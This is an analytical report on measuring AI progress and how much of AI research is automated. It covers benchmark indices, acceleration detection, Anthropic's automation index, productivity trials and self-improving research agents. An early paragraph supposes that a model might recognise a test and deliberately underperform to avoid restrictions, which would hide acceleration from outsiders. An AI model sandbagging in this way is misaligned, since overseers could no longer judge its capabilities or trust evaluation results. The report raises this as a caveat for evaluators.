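An index also saturates, though less visibly. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the difference between 99% and 99.9% corresponds to 11 ECI points, but a few faulty questions could account for it. A score of exactly 100% would imply unlimited capability, so Epoch AI caps scores at 99.9% before fitting. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that this choice affects the results. Few models score well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overstates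 how difficult those benchmarks are. The benchmarks also vary in quality. Epoch AI reviewed eight in October 2026, verified one, rated three as flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

Companies also train their models on the kinds of problems found in benchmarks. If they put more effort into competition mathematics, the index can rise faster while usefulness elsewhere improves at the old rate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. This doesn't prove that the models were tuned to benchmarks, since real work is messier than any benchmark, but it is a reason not to treat a record score as a record in general ability.

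Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, would distort the trend in the other direction. A model might recognise a test and do worse on purpose, for example because a high score would bring restrictions. A developer might also want a dangerous ability to look weak. A constant shortfall of five points would lower every score without changing the slope, but a growing shortfall could hide acceleration. If the true trend doubled from 14 to 28 points a year while the shortfall grew by 14 points a year, measured scores would keep rising by 14 points a year, and outsiders who had only the scores could not tell that progress had sped up.

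### How soon a doubling would show

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. When noise was moderate and every new model followed the faster trend, they detected the change within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Whether progress sped up twofold or eightfold made little difference.

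The method's speed comes with a high rate of false alarms. When the researchers generated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real acceleration were under way in one period out of ten and the method never missed one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues recommend it for flagging periods that deserve a closer look.

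A stricter test takes longer. In this example, the index has been rising by 14 points a year, the old trend is known exactly, and the slope doubles to 28. A new leading model arrives every two months, and its score deviates from the trend independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the analyst needs the difference in slope to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The difference is 14 points a year, so the standard error has to fall to 5 points a year.

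For a line through several models, the standard error of the slope is

*s* / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²,

where *s* is the scatter, *t* is each model's date and *t̄* is the average date. With five models the result is 5.7 points a year, and with six it is 4.3. The sixth model arrives 12 months after the change.

An analyst can detect an acceleration sooner if they know when it began and can rule out a one-off jump at that moment. The new trend line must then start where the old one ends, so three models, or six months, are enough.

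| Scatter around the trend | Months to detect the new slope, if a jump is ruled out | Months to detect it, if a jump is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | 4 | 8 |
| 3 points | 6 | 12 |
| 5 points | 10 | 16 |

The top row is probably too optimistic, although it may seem the most realistic given Epoch AI's data. The 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026 scattered by about 1.2 points around their trend line and arrived every seven or eight weeks. But the 90% interval for a single recent score is about 3 points either side, refits shift the whole scale, and an analyst who checks for a break after every release will get more false alarms than the 5% rate allows.

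Outsiders wait longer because they see only what companies release. If every model comes out three months after the company first has it, the 12 months in the middle row become 15. If the company also releases only every second model, outsiders get one result every four months and need four of them, which takes 16 months, or 19 with the delay. Halving the number of models doesn't double the wait, because results spread over a longer period give a more precise estimate of the slope. After 19 months at the doubled rate, the company's best internal model would be 22 points above the old trend line, a lead equal to 19 months of progress at the old rate.

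This also assumes that the released models are a fair sample. If a company held back its strongest models and released only those that kept pace with competitors, the trend among released models could stay at 14 points a year no matter how long outsiders tracked it.

### One jump or a faster trend

Few analysts dispute that some measures of AI progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues ran their method on real scores and found a break in April 2024, after which the frontier improved 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold threshold they had set. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* likewise reports a 90% acceleration that month, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

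Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted later models. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Overall, the best fit was two straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models, which started higher in 2024 and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. The other three draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

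The 2024 break is poor evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. It came before AI systems did much of the research work, and the new training methods explain it well enough. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, argues that the faster pace will probably be temporary, because companies were expanding reinforcement learning from a small base and can't keep increasing it as quickly once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing power. The essay predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

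It is much less clear whether a second acceleration began in 2026. The case for one rests on a run of strong Anthropic models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a forecast that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February. Todd then estimated that Claude Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's internal version of the index, whose slope rose 1.9-fold. But outside estimates converted to Epoch AI's scale put Mythos at about 161, which was on trend. Todd's best guess at why the results differ is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, which matter more for automating research.

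Todd thinks the most plausible explanations are a fluke, Anthropic catching up after lagging on the index, and an unusually large training run. A large run brings future progress forward, but the company cannot repeat that increase every few months. He also takes seriously the idea that time horizons could lengthen faster and faster without any speed-up in research, because a model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks might manage several months with little further improvement. One reader of his essay objected that junior programmers who can handle a task lasting several weeks cannot necessarily run a project lasting several years. Todd named an 80% horizon of six hours as a result to watch for, well above the three to four hours that Metavert reports.

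Public scores up to mid-2026 give slight evidence of a faster trend. A line through Epoch AI's seven record-setting models up to October 2025 rises by about 13 points a year, and a line through the six from November 2025 to June 2026 rises by about 17. The difference is less than two standard errors and the split date is arbitrary, so chance could easily have produced it. Claude Fable 5.2's score in November fits a steeper line and a single jump equally well.

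Later models' scores can distinguish between these explanations. The record should reach about 188 by November 2027 if Fable 5.2 marked a jump and the old slope continues, or about 202 if the slope has doubled to 28 points a year. Both forecasts assume that Epoch AI's refits keep scores from the two dates comparable.

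## Measuring how much of AI research is done by AI

To tell whether AI has caused a steeper trend in benchmark scores, researchers need to know how much of the research inside AI companies is done by AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics in four groups. The experimental metrics come from tests of AI systems, such as whether a model can replicate a published paper. The survey metrics record what staff report about their use of AI, including its part in major decisions such as launching a large training run. The operational metrics come from monitoring daily work, and the organisational metrics describe the company's staff, spending, computing power and rules. Ten of the 14 metrics relate to how much of the work AI does, while the other four concern only how well people oversee it.

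### Time, money and test scores

The most direct evidence of automation would come from how researchers spend their working hours. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. If researchers spent fewer hours writing code and more hours instructing agents and reviewing their output, that would be strong evidence of automation. A company would have to build the software and address its staff's privacy concerns, and the logs would miss thinking that researchers do away from their computers. The logs also wouldn't measure how much work the agents do, so they would look the same whether a researcher who directs agents for one day a week gets a day's work out of them or a month's.

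Capital's share of research spending is much easier to collect, because companies already keep the accounts. It is the cost of computing power for research divided by all research spending, including salaries. If AI replaces researchers' labour, this share should rise, but it can also rise for other reasons. If a company spends $1 billion on staff and other costs and $2 billion on compute, its capital share is 67%. If chip prices then double and nothing else changes, the share rises to 80%, even though AI is doing no more of the work. A larger training run would also raise the share. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking what the compute is used for. A shift towards running agents for the company's own staff is better evidence of automation than a shift towards training, especially if internal use grows faster than customers' use.

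Tests of research skill also take little extra effort, because companies already run them and often publish the scores. They are a leading indicator of what AI could take over. However, most tests cover software engineering and neglect work such as choosing which ideas to pursue. They also set clear goals, which real research often lacks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

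The table gives Chan and colleagues' ratings of how feasible each measure is to collect.

| Measure | Sign of more automation | Feasibility | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Less coding, more directing and checking of AI | Moderate | Company priorities also change how people spend their time |
| Capital's share of spending | A rising share | High | Chip prices and large training runs also raise it |
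| Tests of research skill | Higher scores | High | Test questions may leak into training data |
| Distribution of compute | More compute for the company's own agents | Moderate to high | Customer demand also changes the split |
| Number of researchers | Fewer researchers | Moderate to high | Partly automated research may need more people |
| AI permissions | More actions without human approval | Moderate to high | Written rules may differ from practice |

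The number of researchers is the easiest indicator to misread. Until AI can do all the work, it makes the people who do the rest more valuable, so a company might hire more researchers even while it automates quickly. Headcount might not fall until very late in that process.

All these measures share a weakness. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last task that only people can do, such as setting research directions, might change the metrics only slightly, even though it could matter most for the speed of progress. Small changes near the top of any such scale therefore deserve more attention than large changes in the middle.

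In their report on the Georgetown workshop, Toner and colleagues conclude that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. They recommend collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones, since nearly everything the public knows comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. Chan and colleagues note that some of the most informative metrics, such as the distribution of compute and AI's part in major decisions, are also among the most commercially sensitive. Governments could collect these in confidence and publish totals for the whole industry.

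### AI's share of code

Companies have found code the easiest part of AI research to count. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Code merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026.

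Anthropic gives two baselines for the eightfold rise in output. *When AI builds itself* compares current output with 2021–2025 in its opening, but compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 in its detailed passage. Output was already rising in 2025, so eight times an average that includes that year would be more than eight times the 2024 level.

The share and the volume are more informative together. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes exactly 80% of it, people still write 1.6 times as much as they did in 2024. Their output would be unchanged if Claude's share were 87.5%. These figures are rough, because the eightfold increase describes the typical engineer and the 80% describes the whole codebase. But unless Claude's share was well above 87.5%, most of its code was in addition to what people used to write, so the value of that extra code matters a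 great deal.

Code volume can grow much faster than research speed. Suppose a project used to take 20 days, with ten days of coding and ten of choosing the experiment, waiting for it and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes 1.25 + 10 = 11.25 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding becomes instant, the project still takes ten days, or twice as fast. This is the fixed limit in Thomas Kwa's analysis, which treats the non-coding work as a strict bottleneck.

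In the example, an engineer who finishes projects 1.8 times as fast should merge 1.8 times as much code if each project needs the same amount. An eightfold rise in merged code means each project now contains about 4.5 times as much code, the other ten days of work now take less time too, or engineers are taking on extra work.

Anthropic describes plenty of work that would not have been done without AI, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. In one of its examples, from April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company had not thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. Counting them as four years of output therefore overstates how much they advanced its research.

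The bottleneck may not be strict, because more code may partly make up for a shortage of other work. In a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, for example, an eightfold rise in coding output multiplies total output by √8, or about 2.8. If the bottleneck is strict and coding is eight times faster, reaching Kwa's lower bound of a twofold uplift would require coding to have been at least 57% of the original work.

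Others expected even less from a high share of AI-written code. The blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, quoted a 2025 guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. One reader questioned this because the disputed figure covered only code that people had committed to the relevant repositories. The objection is fair for useless code, which reviewers should reject, but less convincing for working code that nobody would have paid an engineer to write.

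The quality of AI-written code matters as well as its volume. Many Anthropic employees believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though some disagree. If they are right, poor quality explains less of the gap between code and research than it did a year earlier.

The share of code written by AI will also become less informative as it approaches 100%. A rise from 80% to 90% halves the share that people write but looks like a modest step on a chart. Beyond that, nearly all the change will be in who decides what to build and who checks it. Counts of public code do not help much either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Code's share of public commits on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, at 4.5%. That figure reflects how widely customers use the tool, but it gives very little information about research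 inside AI companies.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that covers research tasks as well as code. It builds on Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which borrows from labour economics the idea of breaking jobs into tasks. The O\*NET database does this for about 1,000 American jobs, but its descriptions of computer research are too broad to track AI's progress. Epoch AI instead listed more than 60 tasks in AI research, such as monitoring training runs, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it.

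Anthropic uses the same scale and labels the levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| AL0 | None |
| AL1 | Marginal: occasional help with looking things up or polishing text |
| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task while a person drives the work |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large pieces under close direction, and a person combines them |
| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves |
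| AL5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The scale resembles the one for self-driving cars, as noted in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. To apply it, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 nodes, including 378 for the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how people carry out each task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

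By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3 itself. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

The index measures real work and covers much more of it than a count of code does. The rise in six months is too large to dismiss, but it does not mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold, because a task counts towards the 26% only when it crosses the line between AL3 and AL4. If many tasks were just below that line in February, a modest improvement could have carried them over together. The full distribution of tasks across the levels in both months would show whether this happened, and an average level would be less prone to sudden jumps.

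The significance of the result also depends on which work Claude leads. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the concern behind the measure as a shift from AI that collaborates to AI that leads and makes consequential decisions, such as the direction of research. A company could reach 26% by handing over routine tests and data cleaning while people kept all such decisions, but reaching it by handing over some of those decisions would be much more significant for recursive self-improvement.

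The most obvious weakness is that Claude models both gathered the evidence and rated it, so the two steps may share the same mistakes. Claude might give AI too much credit when a person made the decisive choice in a conversation that left no record. It might also give AI too little credit, because tasks that people no longer handle may leave few traces in staff messages and documents. The sample could therefore miss the work that has reached AL5.

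Small rating errors could noticeably change the headline figure. Suppose the true share at AL4 is 20%, another 70% is at AL3, and Claude wrongly moves one in ten of the AL3 tasks up a level. The index would then show 27%. But a constant error of this kind probably doesn't explain most of the rise since February, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way. If half of the work had been at AL3 in February, the same error would have produced a reading of at least 5%, but the reported figure was below 1%.

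Human experts could test this by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and a model from another company could rate the same sample. Human ratings would be imperfect too. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective and warns that a list based on how people work could miss new ways AI systems do research. For example, an AI system may not need to write a memo to share its findings. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access similar to that of its own risk assessors, and have them monitor these metrics.

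Anthropic also published how it divided its compute between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July 2026. It chose compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs. The company cautions that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the split does not directly show how much effort goes into safety. The data also covers only one week, so a large training run starting or finishing in that time could change safety's share even if safety staffing stayed the same.

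### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by that month. It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

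OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and their use is growing faster than other teams' use at the company. The researchers also contribute code faster and run more experiments. The company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures because research has many other potential bottlenecks. Its definition of an intern also allows a lot of human help. Yicai reports that people often have to step in on tasks longer than four hours, which is compatible with a system that can finish a three-day task if someone corrects it along the way.

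The best-known figure for Google is AI's share of new code, which its parent company, Alphabet, put at 50% in an early 2026 earnings call cited by Chan and colleagues. Google also builds search, advertising, maps and many other products, so this figure covers much work unrelated to developing AI models.

Anthropic's 80% and Google's 50% are not comparable enough to show that Anthropic is further ahead. Google's figure is a few months older and covers a different mix of work. Companies can also define AI-written code differently. One might include suggestions that engineers accept as they type, while another counts only changes that agents produce. Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's intern are even harder to compare, because the 26% is a share of tasks and the intern is a level of skill.

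The ranking could even reverse depending on the measure. A company's engineers might let AI write nearly all their code but tell it exactly what to write at each step. That company would beat Anthropic on share of code but score close to zero on work that AI leads. A fair comparison would need the same list of tasks, the same raters and the same month at each company. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could hire outside organisations to collect the data in a standard way.

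Incentives may also distort what companies disclose. A company that sells coding agents benefits from reporting a high figure, while Chan and colleagues note that a company worried about government intervention might understate its automation. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that the reported figures are all too high or all too low.

### Surveys and controlled trials

The share of work that AI does differs from the amount of time it saves. The simplest way to estimate the time saved is to ask researchers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true increase was somewhat lower but finds it plausible that many staff did their core work several times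 faster.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is much more sceptical about taking the fourfold figure literally. It quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take a productivity uplift of around 40-fold, about ten times what the company had observed. The essay argues that progress would far more than double if everyone worked 40 times faster, and guesses that a speed-up of about fivefold would be enough to double it. On that view, a literal fourfold speed-up would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its rate of progress.

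The wording of the question accounts for part of the disagreement. "Four times as much output" could mean that a researcher finishes the same project in a quarter of the time, or that they produce four times as many tools, charts and test runs for that project. Only the first would make development of the next model close to four times faster. Chan and colleagues add that people may overrate a new tool because it is new, or underrate it once they are used to it. They may also stop counting a task as part of their job after AI has taken it over.

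A randomised controlled trial decides by chance when people may use AI, so it can measure the effect without relying on their impressions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports one that Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

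The developers therefore believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll to about 2.7-fold, though there is little reason to expect different people with much better tools to make the same error. The trial is outdated as a measure of what AI can do for programmers, but it remains good evidence that experienced people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

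METR's next trial gave results that were more favourable to AI but much less certain. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) estimated that developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

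METR thought the real gains were probably larger than it had measured, because AI had become so useful that it interfered with the experiment. Some developers would not take part if they had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for only five of them. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the tasks that AI helps with, the trial will find a saving of only 8%. Developers who run several agents at once also struggle to say how long any single task took.

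A trial at an AI company would have the same problem, but worse, because few researchers would agree to work without AI. The company could instead give one group the newest model and the other group the previous one. Researchers would probably object less, and the trial would measure the gain from one model generation. If three successive trials each found that researchers worked 1.3 times as fast with the newer model, they would be working about 2.2 times as fast overall, assuming the gains multiply.

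Trials of single tasks would still miss delays that affect a whole project, such as a queue for chips. Randomising teams for several months would capture more of these delays, but a company has few teams and would have to slow some of them down. The result would at least be easier to interpret than much of the current evidence. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic in October 2026 had several plausible interpretations.

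## Testing whether AI designs its successors better than engineers

AI could do most of the work on a new model and still design it worse than engineers would have, so AI's share of the tasks doesn't measure how well it designs. A design here means everything that determines how a company will train its next model, including the architecture, data, algorithms and training schedule. One design is better than another if it yields a more capable model from the same training compute. An AI system designs better than engineers if it produces the better design when both have the same money, chips and calendar time.

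People who say that AI is better than engineers often mean something looser, and at least four claims go by that name.

| Claim | Meaning | Trial that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster execution | AI turns a given design into working code and finished runs sooner | Time both on the same written design |
| Better search | AI finds a better design at equal cost | Give both the same starting point, budget and deadline |
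| Better direction | AI chooses more fruitful questions to work on | Fund proposals blind and compare the results |
| People dispensable | AI alone does at least as well as people working with AI | Compare AI-only teams with mixed teams |

Even if AI beats unaided people at execution, search and direction, people might still improve the result by working with it. Human researchers become dispensable only when AI alone does at least as well as AI and people working together. Forecasters often leave out this comparison. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes the definition of a superhuman AI researcher in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress: a system that can do the best human researcher's job, but faster and at low cost. A company could run many copies of such a system and still gain from keeping its human researchers.

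In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines three milestones by how removing people or AI would affect progress. At adequacy, AI can make some progress without people, however slowly. At parity, removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people. At supremacy, progress would be faster without people, just as computers now play chess better without a human partner. Parity is far short of supremacy. If a company's progress would fall from 100 to 30 without AI and to 40 without people, it has passed parity, but losing its people would still cut its progress by 60%.

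Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because agents left alone would get stuck within weeks. She also pointed out that nobody would hand research over to AI systems that could barely do it, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing.

### How to run the trials

Any AI company could test today whether an agent implements a design faster than an engineer does. It would give both the same written design and the same chips, then time how long each takes to produce code that passes hidden checks. The result depends on how good the checks are, since an agent that finishes in an hour hasn't saved much time if someone later spends two days fixing a bug that the checks missed. Instructions written for a trial also tend to be more complete than those engineers get at work, which favours the agent.

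For search, each side would submit one design, and a separate team would train both at a larger scale and score the resulting models on hidden tests. Companies can do this now with small models, but at frontier scale each extra design needs another very expensive training run. The length of the trial may decide the winner. Agents can try many ideas in the first few hours, but in *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of five research tasks, their performance levelled off after about nine hours. People may gain more than agents from extra weeks, so a fair trial should compare the two sides at several time limits.

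A company could also log each change it adopts for training, who first proposed it and how much it helped. The share of changes that AI originated is easy to misread unless the company weights them by size. Suppose AI originated eight changes that each made training 1% more efficient, and people originated two that each made it 30% more efficient. AI accounts for 80% of the changes but only 13% of the combined (logarithmic) gain. Ideas that emerge from a long exchange between a researcher and a model are also hard to attribute, and people still choose which of AI's ideas to test.

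The choice of research direction takes longest to test. A company would collect proposals from researchers and from AI, rewrite them in one style to hide their origin, and fund a random selection from each group. The same teams should carry out both kinds, so that differences in execution don't affect the comparison. Expert opinions of the proposals are a poor substitute for results. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which experts judged AI's ideas more novel than other experts' ideas, though the advantage narrowed once people carried the ideas out. Experts also disagree with each other. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the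 decisions.

A blind funding trial would need many projects. If 10% of people's projects and 20% of AI's projects succeed, a company needs about 200 projects on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 30% of AI's projects succeeded, about 60 on each side would be enough. A large company could run that many small projects within months, but not that many major research programmes.

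A company can measure how much AI adds by having some teams work without it, but to learn whether people still matter, it also has to have AI do some of the work alone. Anthropic compared all three arrangements on four technical tasks outside AI research. People without Claude took 361 minutes in total, people with Claude took 181 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.7 alone took nine minutes and 35 seconds. The human teams did the tasks in an earlier experiment, so those with Claude probably had an older model, which would exaggerate how much people slow the work. In a separate analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic found that sessions succeeded more often when the user had more expertise in the subject, although the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest.

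Companies could run AI-only teams today on projects lasting a few weeks. But those teams would rely on code, data and ideas that people had produced, so a short trial would understate what the company would lose if all its human staff left.

### Results on tasks with automatic scores

The best-known evidence that AI has overtaken researchers is a test that Anthropic repeats with each model it releases. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites and times the code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Data Science Dojo gives a figure of 69.6 for Claude Mythos 5, apparently on the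 same test.

Claude Mythos Preview's code therefore ran about 13 times as fast as a researcher's would after a day's work. That ratio doesn't measure how much better Claude is as an engineer, because the speed-up depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code is, and a person with several weeks might get far beyond the fourfold speed-up expected from a day's work. The test is good evidence that Claude works faster and, for one narrow kind of design, searches better. It gives little evidence about whether Claude can choose what to work on, since Anthropic sets both the goal and the score. The code trains a small test model, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up in real training, so the gain did not carry over to the next Claude.

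Research benchmarks cover a wider range of work. RE-Bench compares agents with 61 human experts, who worked for eight hours each, on seven research-engineering tasks, according to *Buildrix* (2026). *AI 2027* treated an average score of 1.5 on it as matching the best human coders. Scores on CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. Newer benchmarks leave more for the agent to decide. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes AIRS-Bench, whose 20 tasks come from recent papers and require agents to generate ideas and analyse experiments without starting code. On one ResearchGym task, a single agent run beat the human solution from a paper that a major conference had highlighted, but agents did not do this reliably.

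The best models now score too high on several of these tests for the results to track their progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of the company's automated research tests, and Anthropic did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. METR tested the model on a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models for similar tasks. In November, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

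### Results on research judgement

Anthropic has tested a small part of research direction, the choice of what to try next. It found 129 moments in real coding sessions when a researcher began an unproductive detour. Claude was given only the earlier work and suggested a next step. A second Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%, an increase of about two standard errors.

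Those were all moments when the person had gone wrong. On another 127, when the person's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a fraction *q* of a researcher's decisions are detours, Mythos Preview would win roughly

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of all comparisons, which exceeds half only if *q* is above 68%. With one detour in every ten decisions, it would win about 24%. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore a sign that Claude is improving, but the test gives no reason to think that a researcher should routinely defer to it. It also relies on a model's opinion of where Claude's suggestions would have led.

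Agents had more freedom in Anthropic's April 2026 safety project, which tested how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. If each researcher cost the company $500,000 a year, a week of their time came to about $19,000, so the two efforts may have cost about the same. This is stronger evidence of better search than the code-speed test provides, because the agents had to invent and test methods. But people had set the direction, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the project is not a clear case of AI improving the next generation.

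Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without an automatic score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for computing. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

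The agents handled all the engineering. They repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the experts the researchers had surveyed beforehand. The agents' early hypotheses also resembled the researchers' own. But the agents abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and when AI reviewers found serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

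Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If other companies do the same, independent researchers will have to judge AI's research ability from weaker models than the companies' own staff use.

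Anthropic also found in daily use that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, and kept repeating actions that were not working. On CoBench, an internal test, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. METR rated the same model below expert level on the two tasks that required the most judgement, one of which was conducting and reporting on open-ended research.

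### Systems that improve themselves

An AI system can improve itself by changing its scaffolding, the code around a model that controls how it searches, remembers and checks its work. It can also change the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, changes only scaffolding.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model to reach a target score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and tests the new version. Every version gets the same dollar budget per task, covering both model use and running the code, so a version can't win by spending more. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher on data that the research agent never sees.

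In an eight-day run, Srikanth and colleagues found that seven of 99 proposed rewrites raised the score, together taking it from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the staff's agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was not part of the run. This is good evidence of better search for one part of an AI system. Two more runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites, so the size of the gain may vary a lot.

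The staff's agent ran the outer loop throughout, so the system proposing improvements was designed by people and did not improve during the run. In what they call the ignition test, the researchers put an improved agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the staff's agent over three runs each. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the staff's. The improved agent got close to its final score after roughly 20 steps instead of 40, but with only three runs on each side, the researchers call the result inconclusive. The underlying models stayed the same, so none of the improvement reached a next-generation model.

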